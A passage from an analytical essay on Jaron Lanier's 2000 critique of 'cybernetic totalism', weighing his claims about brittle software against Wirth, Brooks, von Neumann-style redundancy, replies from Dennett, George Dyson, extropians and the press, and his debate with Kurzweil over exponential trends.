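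Brittleness also makes old code hard to replace. In *The Gory Antigora* (2006), an essay for the website Cato Unbound, Lanier argued that small changes to software too often cause crashes from which observers learn nothing, so people can't adapt it smoothly. He thought this leads to lock-in. He had already written in the manifesto that larger programs tend to contain more old code, and that programmers spend more time on subtle incompatibilities between pieces that other people wrote for other purposes as a program grows.

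Haste makes software more brittle. Planning ahead to spare future programmers trouble is slow and expensive, so programmers take shortcuts. Lanier blamed Moore's law for part of this haste, because companies hurry out new versions to get some use from each generation of processors. He thought many of these failings might appear "even if non-human agents were writing the code".

In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) measured how easily programs break. They randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, then ran the altered versions through the original tests. On average, 36.8% of the changes made no difference to the results, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. One reason is that many different programs can do the same job. For example, a routine that sorts a list by splitting it in two can sort either half first. Schulte and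 colleagues also planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 altered versions of each that still passed the other tests. For eight of the programs, at least one altered version happened to fix the bug.

Software therefore tolerates random changes better than Lanier supposed, which gives some support to the historian George Dyson, who answered him in 2000 by praising sloppy code as a kind of primordial soup. But nearly two-thirds of the random changes still made a program fail a test, and a program that passes its tests can still fail in situations they do not cover. The experiment also altered one program at a time, whereas Lanier's worst cases arose where large programs from different sources had to work together.

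### The indexing program

To explain the problem to non-technical people, Lanier used the example of a program that searched his files by content. To answer quickly, it had to read all the files in advance and build an index. In about 1990, this took an hour on his laptop. By 2000 he had a laptop that was much faster and held much more, but the indexing took all night.

Lanier gave no figures, but some invented ones show what could have happened. Suppose that his processor became 100 times faster, roughly what ten years of doubling every eighteen months would produce, and that his files also grew 100-fold, from 1 million words to 100 million. Then

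new time = old time × (growth in work ÷ gain in speed)

How much the work grows depends on the method. When the number of words, *n*, rises from a million to a hundred million, a method whose work is proportional to *n* does 100 times as much. Sorting the words takes work proportional to *n* log *n*, which grows 133-fold because log *n* rises by a third. Comparing every word with every other would take work proportional to *n*², or 10,000 times as much. The processor may also have to wait for the disk. If disk access became only 10 times faster, a job that mostly reads and writes files would speed up only 10-fold.

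| How the work grows | What sets the pace | Growth in work | Gain in speed | New time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | Processor | 100 | 100 | 1 hour |
| *n* log *n* | Processor | 133 | 100 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| *n*² | Processor | 10,000 | 100 | 100 hours |
| *n* | Disk | 100 | 10 | 10 hours |

A slow disk fits Lanier's story best, since it would have taken ten hours, or about a night. An *n*² method would have taken the laptop four days, and competent programmers do not build indexes that way. The textbook method in Stanford NLP's *Blocked sort-based indexing* sorts in *n* log *n* steps and usually spends most of its time reading the documents and merging partial results on disk.

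Lanier mentioned that his hard disk's capacity had grown faster than its connection speed, and compared the result to a traffic jam. But he treated this as a complication, secondary to the "fundamental" point that work often grows faster than data. If the disk was the cause, his example mainly shows one piece of hardware lagging behind another. Bad programming may have added to the delay, because a disk is far slower when a program makes it jump around than when it reads straight through. Engineers were also finding ways around the bottleneck. In *Rules of Thumb in Data Engineering*, Gray and Shenay (2000) advised keeping ready copies of data in storage to save disk bandwidth and people's time.

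With these numbers, the new laptop indexes 100 times as much text in ten times as long, which is ten times as much per hour. Lanier waited longer because he had more text to index, so the example doesn't show that computers got worse.

Lanier's point about work outgrowing data is stronger for harder problems. A program that tries every combination of *n* items must check 2^*n* of them, so each extra item doubles the work. A computer a million times faster could handle only twenty more items in the same time. For problems like this, thirty years of Moore's law makes little difference, and only a better method helps.

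It is less clear that this applies to machine intelligence. Lanier's argument works when the problem grows along with the hardware, as his collection of files did, but a human brain stays the same size. If Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS was anywhere near right, each doubling of computer speed brought machines closer to a fixed target. The work of finding the right program among all the possible ones might grow steeply, though, and Lanier's doubts about evolving software are more relevant to that problem than the example of his laptop.

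### Human error or the nature of software

Lanier asked whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or because the difficulty is intrinsic. He wrote that this was "the single most important question related to the future of mankind" if the forecasts of Kurzweil, Drexler and Moravec had any credibility. Better programmers or clever machines might overcome human error, but an intrinsic difficulty would obstruct the machines too.

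In a 1995 article, Niklaus Wirth, the designer of the programming language Pascal, blamed people for slow software. He credited his colleague Martin Reiser with the observation that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster, which programmers now call Wirth's law. *Episode 56* of the podcast Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programmers recounts his main example, a text editor that grew from about 8 kilobytes in the 1970s to 800 kilobytes by the 1990s without doing more. Wirth thought companies added features because each customer wanted different ones, that buyers mistook complexity for power, and that the race to be first to market left no time for good design.

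Wirth offered Oberon, a compact language and operating system he had built with one colleague, as evidence that none of this was necessary. He concluded, in a passage that the blogger Michael Tsai reprinted in *On the Insecurity of Software Bloat* (2024), that the growth of software was "not a 'law of nature'" and that engineers could avoid it. The podcast's host, Graham Lee, objects that Oberon had no customers or market to reach. Wirth had shown what two academics could do without commercial pressure, but he hadn't shown how to remove it. That pressure remained decades later, when the programmer Bert Hubert complained in *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software* (2024) of 350-megabyte packages that draw graphs and simple products that import 1,600 pieces of other people's code.

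Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers, thought that much of the difficulty of software was intrinsic. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1987), first published in 1986, divides the difficulties into accidental ones, which come from the tools of the day, and essential ones, which come from what the program has to do. Writing a program in the machine's own code is an accidental difficulty, which programming languages closer to human notation had largely removed. Working out how a payroll system should treat every kind of employee is an essential one.

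Brooks gave four reasons why the essential part is hard:

- **Complexity.** Programmers turn any repeated part into a single shared one, so a bigger program has more *different* parts, and the ways they interact multiply faster than the parts do.
- **Conformity.** A program has to fit institutions and other programs whose rules follow no common principle, because different people designed them.
- **Changeability.** People keep finding new uses for successful software, and it outlives the machines it was written for.
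- **Invisibility.** Software has no shape in space, so nobody can draw a plan of it as an architect draws a building.

Brooks then worked out the most that better tools could achieve. If a fraction *a* of the work is accidental, removing all of it makes programmers at most 1/(1 − *a*) times as productive. A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths, and he doubted that it was still so high. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade, and that software would never improve twofold every two years as hardware did. He considered hardware the anomaly, because no other technology in history had improved its performance for the price a millionfold in thirty years. He still expected many smaller innovations together to bring a tenfold improvement.

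Wirth and Brooks disagree less than they seem to, because Wirth mostly complained that programs are large and slow, and Brooks that they are hard to design. Lanier's question combines the two complaints. Avoidable bloat is a poor reason to expect machine intelligence to fail, because word processors are sluggish when their makers have little reason to make them fast, and anyone building a mind on expensive computers would have a strong reason to make it fast.

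Brooks therefore supports Lanier's argument better. His account of conformity closely matches Lanier's complaint about incompatible pieces of code, and he considered and rejected artificial intelligence as a remedy. He argued that the hard part of programming is deciding what to say, and he could not see how recognising speech or images would help with that. He expected more from expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists, but mainly as a way to pass good practice on to beginners.

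Some researchers still apply the distinction to programs that write code. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) argues that these tools reduce the effort of implementation but leave people to understand the problem, settle the requirements and check the results. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that organisations must maintain generated code for as long as they use it.

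Essential work is still possible, since human programmers do it every day. Brooks gave good reasons why no tool would make those programmers enormously faster. But to rule out machine succession, Lanier needed the stronger claim that no machine could learn to do the essential work itself, and Brooks's argument does not establish that. Brooks was judging the AI of the 1980s, which mostly followed rules written by people. Training a network on examples, as Kurzweil proposed, avoids some of the work of specifying exactly what the program should do.

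### Germs, owls and operating systems

Lanier did not claim to know whether the difficulty with software is intrinsic. He offered "metaphorical support" for the view that it is, joking that he would have to become a cybernetic totalist for a moment to do so. He wrote that if species are programs, then nature has a software crisis too. Evolution has changed its own methods, for instance by introducing sex, but it has always been slow. He suggested that this is because living things are so complicated that finding a new arrangement that works takes a very long time.

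Lanier noticed that both nature and software build up in layers that change at different speeds. Operating systems change more slowly than the applications that run on them, and browsers change more slowly than the web pages they display. Some of his colleagues thought they only needed to find one fast layer and wait for Moore's law. A neural network running on Linux, for example, might grow until it had an insight and rewrote the operating system.

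Lanier replied that in every known example, a layer that can change fast cannot change very much. Germs soon become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Programmers could quickly write a new Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page, but it looked much like other applets.

One of Lanier's own examples contradicts this. He cited the human mind, in which a slow layer of inherited nature supports a faster layer of upbringing and learning. Human genes have changed little in the past ten thousand years, but the faster layer has changed enormously, as people took up farming, writing and computer science.

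The colleagues' scenario also includes more than machine intelligence requires. People think without redesigning their brain cells, and a neural network might likewise become very capable while Linux still managed its files. The slow layer matters only if it prevents the fast one from doing something important. A web browser limited what an applet could do, but an operating system lets a program carry out almost any computation that the hardware has the speed and memory for.

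### A planet of helpdesks

Lanier expected that if hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre, the one great benefit would be a vast number of jobs. After another twenty or thirty years of Moore's law, he thought, maintaining the world's computers would occupy almost everyone alive. He called this "a planet of helpdesks" and said it would achieve the socialist dream of full employment by capitalist means.

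He was partly joking, and the prediction can't be taken literally. Thirty years of doubling every eighteen months would multiply the world's computing power a millionfold, even if people spent no more on computers. If only 10,000 people had maintained all the computers of 2000, and the work grew in proportion to computing power, the job would need 10 billion people by 2030, more than the world was likely to have. Companies would stop buying computers well before then, because the upkeep would cost more than the machines were worth. Either the human work per unit of computing falls very steeply, which would mean software is improving in at least one important way, or demand for computers collapses and Moore's law ends.

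Lanier's prediction for biotechnology was more sober. Laboratories and companies were building useful databases and modelling programs, but each tool worked in isolation and required users to adapt to it. Lanier thought the tools were valuable enough that people would adapt, and that the industry would face decades of expensive trouble moving data between them. Nobody was assembling a giant electronic brain full of biological knowledge, and sleep-deprived researchers would have to transfer the data by hand until some "fabled future time" when software could connect the tools by itself. This is an early stage of lock-in, when laboratories still have some choice because they can agree on a common format and exchange data without any advance in software.

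Lanier expected near-immortality to remain a luxury for the same reason. He thought the computing side of such treatments would become *more* expensive even if everything else got cheaper. Brooks's paper contains a good objection, which is that software is expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to copy, so the cost per user falls as the number of users grows. A program that could reliably redesign human cells might cost a fortune to write, but the second patient could use the same program. The price would stay high only if every patient needed new software or if the owner chose to keep it high.

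Copying also weakens Lanier's claim that bad software is the best insurance the species has. He imagined, as a joke, a Windows crash stopping superintelligent robots just as they were about to consume humanity. But that protection would end once one team anywhere wrote a good enough program and someone copied it. Bad software also creates dangers, because, as Brooks observed, complicated programs contain states that nobody has pictured, which give intruders hidden entrances. Bugs may hinder an attacker's tools, but they also leave hospitals and power stations open to attack.

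### What Lanier predicted, and with what conditions

Cave summarised Lanier as believing that code could not keep up with processing power "and it never will." Those are the journalist's words, and they go further than the essay. Lanier attached conditions to most of his technical predictions:

- **Progress in general.** He saw no evidence that Moore's law was "steep enough to outrun all these problems without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements."
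- **Reliability.** Getting computers to do specific, complicated tasks in a way that was reliable but easy to modify, with no crashes or security breaches, was "essentially impossible". People could only approximate it, at great expense.
- **Machine engineers.** Computers would not become "semi-autonomous, superintelligent, virtuoso engineers", if the past half century of software progress was a guide to the next. That takes the prediction to about 2050.
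- **Neural networks.** He rejected the idea that Moore's law would make a network large and fast enough "to achieve a moment of insight and rewrite its own operating system." His reason was that fast layers had never changed much in any known example, which he said "might be an inherent trade-off".
- **The Turing test.** A program would "certainly" win the cash prize in the annual Turing test contest in the coming years. He would not have counted this as proof of intelligence.

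The list does not include a claim that machine intelligence is impossible. Lanier thought faster hardware would not be enough by itself, and Kurzweil agreed. Kurzweil expected the missing ideas to arrive on time because he thought progress in methods accelerated too, but Lanier thought nobody could foresee those ideas and so nobody should count on them.

The phrase about unforeseen achievements makes Lanier hard to refute. If machines did become virtuoso engineers, he could always say that someone had made an unforeseen discovery. Whether that defence would be fair depends on how the machines got there. Researchers already had neural networks and the basic methods for training them in 2000. If much larger versions of those networks turned out to be enough, Lanier would be wrong even by his own careful wording. If success needed new ideas, he would be right as worded, but his reassurance would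 still have failed. Bad software would have protected people only until someone had those ideas, and he did not estimate how long that would take.

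## The first replies, September to December 2000

Lanier addressed his essay to the contributors to Edge, and by 25 September they were replying in the Reality Club, the site's section for responses. Edge's *archive 2000* (2000) lists thirteen participants, including the physicists Freeman Dyson, Lee Smolin and Philip Anderson, the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling, and Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*. Other writers soon quoted the replies of Dennett, George Dyson, Kevin Kelly and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who each objected to a different part of the essay.

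A second discussion began on 29 September on the mailing list of the extropians, a movement that hoped to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. Many of them held the beliefs Lanier had described.

### Dennett's dilemma

Dennett asked Lanier whether he was complaining that the totalists' dream was impossible "for deep reasons", in which case nobody needed to fear its coming true, or that people had to resist the totalists because they might succeed. In the passage that McCarty reproduced, Dennett offered a middle course, which he took to be the best reading of the essay. On this reading, the totalists are wrong, but if people take them seriously, people will end up creating something other than the dream, and it will be evil.

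This reading is at least consistent. Alchemists could never have made gold, but some still poisoned themselves with mercury. It also fits Lanier's main objection to AI, that people who believed in it were already producing bad software. But bad software is much less serious than evil, and the middle reading does not cover the harm Lanier feared most, that the rich would become a separate species. That would take only expensive biotechnology and unequal wealth, and it could happen even if nobody had ever believed in machine minds.

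The middle reading also conflicts with Lanier's claim that bad software is humanity's best insurance. If belief in AI makes software worse, the totalists have been increasing that protection, and the well-made software Lanier wanted would reduce it. He could have answered that software may be pleasant to use and still too unreliable to run an army of robots, but he treated unpleasantness and unreliability as parts of one problem.

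Dennett's two options don't include Lanier's position, that machine minds would have to wait for unforeseen discoveries. Someone who thinks such a machine is far off can say that the forecasters have the date wrong and still worry about what will happen if one is eventually built. Lanier therefore avoids the dilemma, but his reassurance is only temporary.

Dennett found the same tension in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1976. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and he was disturbed that people confided in it. He concluded that computers should not do some jobs, such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if they could. That moral argument would hold even if his doubts about machine intelligence proved wrong. Lanier's argument about responsibility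 would also hold if machines became intelligent, since people would still be responsible for the machines they build.

Dennett also used the comparison with Weizenbaum to warn Lanier about admirers. He recalled that Weizenbaum had made reasoned criticisms but attracted a crowd of European intellectuals who struck anti-technology poses and understood almost nothing about computers. "These folks will love your message, but they are not your friends," he told Lanier, and urged him to write for people who would try to understand. Lanier had already published some of the material in a German newspaper.

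Du Pasquier (2002), in *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*, quotes a blunter line from elsewhere in Dennett's reply: "Grow up and do some real criticism, worth responding to." This was fair to Lanier's remarks on consciousness. Lanier had said that he lacked the patience to prove that arguments about machine sentience were futile, suggested that his opponents denied having experiences mostly because they enjoyed annoying people, and repeated his joke that only certain professional philosophers could be proved to have no inner life. Dennett's line was less fair to the pages on software, where Lanier gave reasons that an engineer could check.

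Lanier had wondered in the essay what Dennett made of the sixth belief. Dennett gave part of an answer when, according to Du Pasquier, he dismissed the hope of achieving physical immortality soon through cell repair as a foolish fantasy that underestimated the complexity of life. He regarded people as machines but still rejected one of the futurists' favourite predictions, for a reason much like Lanier's own. His remark also counted against Lanier's fear that the very rich might become nearly immortal by the middle of the century.

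### George Dyson's praise of sloppy code

George Dyson, the author of *Darwin among the Machines*, agreed that software was bad but thought this would help digital life to develop. He began with early computers, whose programs people could debug but whose parts might fail from one moment to the next. In a paper published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to get reliable results from such parts. The simplest version of the idea is a vote, in which three copies of a component do the same calculation and the machine takes the majority answer. If each copy fails independently with probability *p*, the majority is wrong with probability

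3p² − 2p³

If each copy fails once in a hundred times, the majority fails about three times in ten thousand. The part that counts the votes can also fail, so von Neumann spread the voting over bundles of wires so that no single part was essential.

Dyson claimed that reliable code on bad hardware and bad code on reliable hardware give the "same results", but this is not true when copies of a program vote on an answer. Hardware faults are random, so two copies seldom fail together, whereas a bug is present in every copy. If a program answers one question in a hundred wrongly, three copies will all give the same wrong answer to that question. Three different programs would do better, but they would cost about three times as much to write, and the programmers might all make mistakes at the same difficult point.

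On the extropians' list, Sandberg (2000), in *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"*, defended software by comparing it with other kinds of engineering. He wrote that all engineers use imperfect tools and make mistakes, and that they correct for them with failsafes, redundancy and quality checks. He argued that if Lanier's argument were sound, it would apply to them too, and every design would end up as a certified but inoperable pile of redundancy. This is a good reply to the claim that imperfection alone dooms a complicated product, but a weaker one to the problem of brittleness. An engineer who is unsure of a beam can make it twice as thick, but a programmer can't add a margin of safety to a program in the same way.

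Dyson's more interesting argument was about evolution. He described the world's old subroutines, crashing copies of Windows and "living fossil operating systems" as a primordial soup that was pushing computers towards the "template-based addressing" that had worked so well in molecular biology. Ordinary programs find data by its exact address, so a program that reads memory location 5,001 instead of 5,000 gets something unrelated. In a cell, a molecule finds its partner by shape, wherever the partner is, and a slightly imperfect match often works. Software that found things by resemblance would tolerate small errors, so more of the small changes to it would leave it still able to run, which evolution requires.

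Freeman Dyson, George's father, compared the point to the end of his book *Origins of Life*, as McCarty mentioned. He argued there that life began with a rough chemistry that tolerated errors and only later acquired exact copying.

If George Dyson was right, bad software would not protect people from machine succession and might help bring it about. He thought this should reassure people who loved technology and unsettle those who feared it. But he gave no timescale, and Lanier had already allowed that tiny machines might evolve as slowly as natural organisms and do little for millions of years. People also do most of the selecting in Dyson's soup. Programmers patch the programs that crash, and companies keep old ones because their data depends on them. As long as people do most of the selecting, digital evolution depends on human choices, as Lanier maintained.

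### Brooks, Searle and the computer metaphor

Rodney Brooks, director of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in his reply of 25 September that Lanier "turns out to be a closet Searlean", a remark that Kurzweil later quoted on Edge. The philosopher John Searle had argued that running a program is never enough to produce understanding. In his best-known example, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to give good answers to questions in Chinese, without understanding a word.

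Many critics reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rulebook and room. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *The problems with the Chinese room argument* (2019) supports this by imagining a room that could answer unplanned questions about the village it grew up in and the schools it went to. The blogger argues that at some point we should consider that something in the system really thinks it grew up in China. Searle's answer to the whole-system reply was that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

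Lanier shared some of Searle's views. According to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, Searle's first main reason for rejecting the computer model was that consciousness is the essence of the mind. Lanier had pressed a similar point on Dennett. Lanier's remark that Martians might not be able to tell a Macintosh from a space heater also resembles an argument that Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam discussed. The argument is that if computation depends on how someone interprets a physical object, then a person could interpret the moving particles in a rock or a blackboard as a running program, and even as a mind.

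Moravec had responded to this argument in his *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil* (1999). He accepted the strange conclusion about rocks but thought it harmless, because the interpretations would be too complex for anyone to work out and the minds in question could never affect everyday life. His answer also suggests that a Martian who knew nothing about human customs might still recognise a Macintosh as a computer, because there is a fairly simple way to interpret a Macintosh as computing and none for a space heater.

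Kurzweil explained Brooks's charge by saying that Lanier, like Searle, just assumed that a computer could not be as subtle or as conscious as a brain. But Lanier claimed less than Searle, who offered the Chinese room as a proof. Lanier openly said that leaving computers outside his circle of empathy was a matter of faith.

Cave reported that Brooks also wanted Lanier to give up the idea "that we are different from machines in some fundamental, ineffable way". Lanier could have done so and kept his argument about software. A living cell is a machine in Brooks's sense, and nobody in 2000 knew how to build one. If people are machines, then some machines can think, but it does not follow that programmers will soon build a thinking machine. Since a machine could displace people without being conscious, Brooks's charge matters to which things deserve empathy but has little bearing on whether machines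 would soon succeed people.

Lanier had named Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, among the writers entranced by a broad interpretation of Darwin. Kelly defended the computer metaphor by its results, writing in a line that Cave quoted that right now almost anything "will yield up new insights by imagining it as computer code." Lanier could have agreed, since he had complained only of people who confuse "the viability of a perspective with its triumphant superiority". A metaphor can be fruitful without being the best one, and by writing "right now" Kelly allowed that this one might not stay fruitful. A reader on the community weblog MetaFilter (2000) noted that people once compared the universe to clockwork and the soul to electricity, and guessed that the next comparison would come from biotechnology.

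Lanier answered the Reality Club in November. Another MetaFilter reader complained that Lanier had dismissed Brooks by repeating the caricature Brooks had objected to. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier (2000) restated the last claim of his responses, that fundamental intellectual achievement is not inexorably speeding up. This strengthens the original essay's case against Kurzweil, who expected the missing discoveries to come faster and faster. If discoveries are not speeding up, a steady trend in hardware can't be used to predict when the missing ones will come.

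### The extropians

Several extropians recognised their own views in the essay. Leitl told the list that Lanier was "not stupid" and made several points, but said he had already spotted some non sequiturs and would address them when he had time. On 6 October Corwyn Alambar, in a post headed *Cybernetic Totalism?*, called the essay more of a "hit piece" on singularitarians and on hopeful views of the future. He had found it through a newspaper's website, so it might reach a large audience, and he asked whether anyone was preparing a rebuttal. In late November Fehlinger (2000) reintroduced the essay to the list in *A harrumph at the Singularity*, describing it as a criticism of a "familiar complex of ideas".

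An editor at the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, was just as annoyed. He summarized Lanier's position as "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded", though he admitted this was uncharitable. He also recalled Lanier once telling him that his extropianism was "contaminated by compassion and humility", and he thought Lanier still believed that anyone who looked forward to a posthuman future must hate humanity.

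Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Lanier's losing his edge?*, went through most of the essay belief by belief. He called it "a fantastically good piece of work" as a summary of the outlook, and agreed with most of the list. He also agreed with Lanier that the fifth belief was false in 2000, but expected it to become true once a computer could hold a mind equal to a person's, because faster hardware would then mean more researchers or faster ones. If an improvement takes 1,000 years of one person's thought, 1,000 simulated researchers could make it in a year, or in six months on hardware twice as fast. Progress would keep accelerating unless each improvement needed so much more thought than the last that the extra thought cancelled the gain in speed. Fabulich admitted that this might happen, and that the singularity would then not come any time soon.

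The totalists Lanier described expected better hardware to lead to a machine mind, but Fabulich's argument depended on having the mind first. He said little about who would write it. He argued that creativity happens under the laws of physics, so "SOME computer or other can do the ...". This is the confusion of ideal computers with real ones that Lanier had complained about, since a suitable program may exist in principle without anyone being able to find it.

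Fabulich did better against Lanier's claim that belief in AI produces bad software. He pointed out sarcastically that Google also tried to guess what its users wanted, and people did not hate it or mistake it for a moral agent. But Google let users choose from a list of guesses, while Word changed what they had typed. The comparison suggests that users disliked losing control and did not object to clever programs.

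Fabulich also warned against leaving a being that deserves empathy outside the circle. He imagined androids with jobs and families that had grown up thinking they were human, and someone taking one away from its family on the grounds that it cried only because it was programmed to. He wrote that refusing such androids moral consideration would be bigotry. Lanier had said that his choice rested on faith, so he had no principle for excluding them and could only have replied that the computers of 2000 were nothing like them.

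Sandberg conceded more than most of Lanier's critics. He agreed that there was "an awful amount of badly thought out fluff" about the technological future and admitted to having written some of it. He worried about people combining powerful technology with the idea of a "technocalyptic manifest destiny", which is close to what Lanier had said about historical predestination. He thought Lanier had dismissed AI with too little argument and that the essay missed its mark in many places. But he expected some circles to cite it widely, and wanted someone to write a good rebuttal or, better still, another half of a manifesto.

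Moss (2000), in *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"*, thought the essay "very confused" but drew from it the argument that people cannot use a fully autonomous machine, any more than they can use a self-driving car that takes no passengers, and that evolving an artificial brain does not teach anyone how brains work. On this argument, autonomous AI is useless both as technology and as science, so people who pursue it must have some quasi-religious reason. The first claim is doubtful, because employers get useful work out of autonomous people. A company might want a machine that could do the same work for less, and the profit would be reason enough to build it.

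Moss also agreed with Lanier that machine successors, Moravec's "mind children", were not inevitable. He thought people would soon be able to choose which parts of themselves to preserve, and that the extropians had not worked out what was worth preserving. He suggested testing whether a humanlike software agent makes the best interface by having a skilled computer operator play the agent. If users found even a human assistant awkward, a more intelligent program would be unlikely to help.

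### The press

The essay soon circulated well beyond Edge and the extropians. People had sent a writer at the technology blog Techdirt the link so many times that he joked anyone who had missed the essay must have been hiding in a hole.

In an article that first appeared in the online magazine Salon, Cave wrote that Joy condemned science for what it could do, while Lanier condemned it for failing to recognise its limits. But Cave also described Lanier as warning that research such as Moravec's would "cause suffering for millions of people". Lanier had used those words about an ideology that might spread through everyday software. By applying them to the research itself, Cave placed Lanier on both sides of Dennett's dilemma, as believing both that the machines were impossible to build and that it was terrible to work on them.

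Blume's complaint in The American Prospect that respondents stuck to practical matters is only partly fair. Kelly defended the computer metaphor, Brooks defended the view that people are machines, and Fabulich defended the first belief, arguing that a computer could simulate any physics precise enough to test. But all three defended particular beliefs, while Blume wanted someone to ask whether a single theory of everything was dangerous in itself. He blamed the silence on that question on a digital culture that had missed postmodernism and its suspicion of grand syntheses. Lanier may have contributed to it by giving readers a numbered list and asking them to judge the point about real computers separately.

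Blume also explained how a broad reading of Darwin might support the inevitability claim. If evolution is an algorithm, as he took the totalists to believe, then a big-brained species was almost bound to appear, and artificial intelligence was bound to follow. Lanier preferred Gould's view that humans were an accident. Even if evolution is an algorithm, its results need not be inevitable. Shuffling a pack of cards is a mechanical procedure, yet any card can end up on top.

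## The exchange with Ray Kurzweil, 2000 to 2006

Kurzweil did not answer Lanier on Edge that autumn, but the two men spoke one after the other at a technology event in Atlanta while Lanier was still writing his responses to the Reality Club. Kurzweil showed a series of exponential curves and labelled them a "countdown" to the singularity. Lanier added a postscript about the talk, and Edge published it on 20 November 2000. Kurzweil replied the following July, and the argument continued until 2006, with others joining in.

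### Lanier's postscript

Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck by choosing points that fit the curves he wants to find." As an example, he said a pessimist could plot Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the recent failures on Mars, then extend the line and conclude that space exploration was bound to wind down. Lanier had heard opponents of NASA's budget argue this way. He thought their argument was worthless and Kurzweil's was essentially similar.

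Lanier also objected that Kurzweil's curves mixed unlike things. One slide traced computing power from mechanical calculators to chips, while another ran from the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main groups of animals appeared, to modern technology. The first slide is much easier to defend, because anyone can measure how many calculations a dollar buys. Kurzweil (2001) replied in *One Half of an Argument* that adding more machines only made the trend clearer, and asked whether Lanier really thought some calculator from 1901 was better value than a computer from 2001.

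Even this kind of chart had critics. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, complained that people had stretched Moore's law far beyond Moore's own assumptions. MIRI, as the Singularity Institute was later called, remarked in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that Kurzweil seemed to use a fairly loose definition of "exponential". These critics disputed how steady the growth was, but nobody doubted that computers had become enormously cheaper.

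The history of life is harder to plot, because milestones have no unit and the person drawing the curve decides what counts as one. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) responded by combining fifteen lists of important events, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The combined list showed the same acceleration. That is decent evidence that he had not rigged the chart himself, but the lists may agree because their compilers all shared a bias. People know the recent past in more detail, so they may count the personal computer and the web as two events and a hundred thousand years of stone tools as one.

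Lanier's next example was the dinosaurs, which apparently grew huge through a kind of arms race. A "Kurzweilosaurus", he wrote, would have predicted descendants tall enough to touch the moon and, not long after, as big as the universe. Instead the race stopped, perhaps because something from space hit the Earth, and later animals competed in other ways. Lanier suggested that evolution searches a vast range of possible designs and sometimes finds a small region it can explore very quickly. On this view, history contains many local, bounded exponential processes that do not combine into a single curve.

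He also recalled that *Time* magazine predicted in 1966 that by 2000 no American would work for a living and every citizen would receive a comfortable income in the post. *Time*'s *The Futurists* was more cautious. It cited one estimate that 10% of the population would be working, compared with 40% in 1966, and another that even families without work would have $30,000 to $40,000 a year. It added that most futurists still expected work to be the only way to gain responsibility and power.

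The forecast still failed badly, and it is Lanier's best example because the trend behind it continued. Technology improved and productivity rose exponentially, yet people went on working. Lanier's possible explanations included the public's rejection of nuclear power, growing inequality, and a work ethic entrenched in law and habit. He added that some of the forces that cancel an exponential trend are exponential too, as when population growth in India absorbed the gains from high-yield crops. Kurzweil answered only that one wrong prediction does not discredit all discussion of trends. That is true, but Lanier's example also raises the question of how well anyone can predict what people will do with machines from a trend in the machines themselves.

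Lanier admitted that he wanted to believe in one smooth curve, moral progress. In the 1960s, he wrote, someone could have plotted the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage and the civil rights movement, and predicted a singularity in about 1969. Many people of that generation were depressed when it did not come.

### Successive S-curves

Kurzweil agreed that every burst of growth ends. He described the progress of each computing technology as an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as the technology approaches its limits. When engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further, they turned to transistors, which started a new S-curve. Computing power kept growing exponentially across the series of technologies, although no single technology sustained that growth.

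Lanier and Kurzweil disagreed mainly about what follows the levelling off. After the dinosaurs, animals competed on something other than size, whereas transistors did the same job as vacuum tubes, but better. Kurzweil explained the difference by saying that being bigger may or may not help an animal, but cheaper computing is always an advantage.

Kurzweil's argument for exponential growth in computing requires new technologies to keep arriving on time. Suppose, for illustration, that each technology improves computing power a thousandfold before it levels off, and that a successor is ready every twenty years. A thousand is about 2^10, so computing power doubles every two years on average. If successors take forty years to arrive, it doubles every four years, and if none arrives, growth stops. Kurzweil thought that engineers feel more pressure to find the next technology as the current one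 nears its limits. By 2001, he wrote, dozens of projects were already developing three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips.

The history of transport shows that pressure does not always produce a successor. Lanier blamed lock-in for the slow progress in transport, since cars and freeways "did not scale cheaply or elegantly." Kurzweil blamed a lack of demand, because telephones and virtual meetings had replaced many journeys. His explanation is hard to believe, since airlines carried more than twice as many passengers in 2000 as in 1980, and most of them would have preferred a faster trip.

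Kurzweil also asked why lock-in had not held back the Internet, which has a huge and complicated infrastructure. Lock-in had not stopped the Internet from growing, but it had made the foundations hard to change. Most of the network still used an addressing standard from 1981, although engineers had written a replacement in the 1990s.

### Engineer's pessimism and the record of software

Kurzweil thought Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", a phrase he borrowed from his colleague Lucas Hendrich. He argued that an engineer absorbed in today's difficulties underestimates what the whole field will achieve. His main example was the human genome. In 1985 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, so they scoffed at a plan to finish the job in fifteen years.

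At a constant pace the job would have taken 10,000 years. If the pace doubled every year, the biochemists would have transcribed 1, then 2, then 4 ten-thousandths, and the total after *n* years would be

(2^n − 1) / 10,000

This passes 1 in the fourteenth year. The biochemists had made a real mistake, and someone who understood exponential growth could have corrected it.

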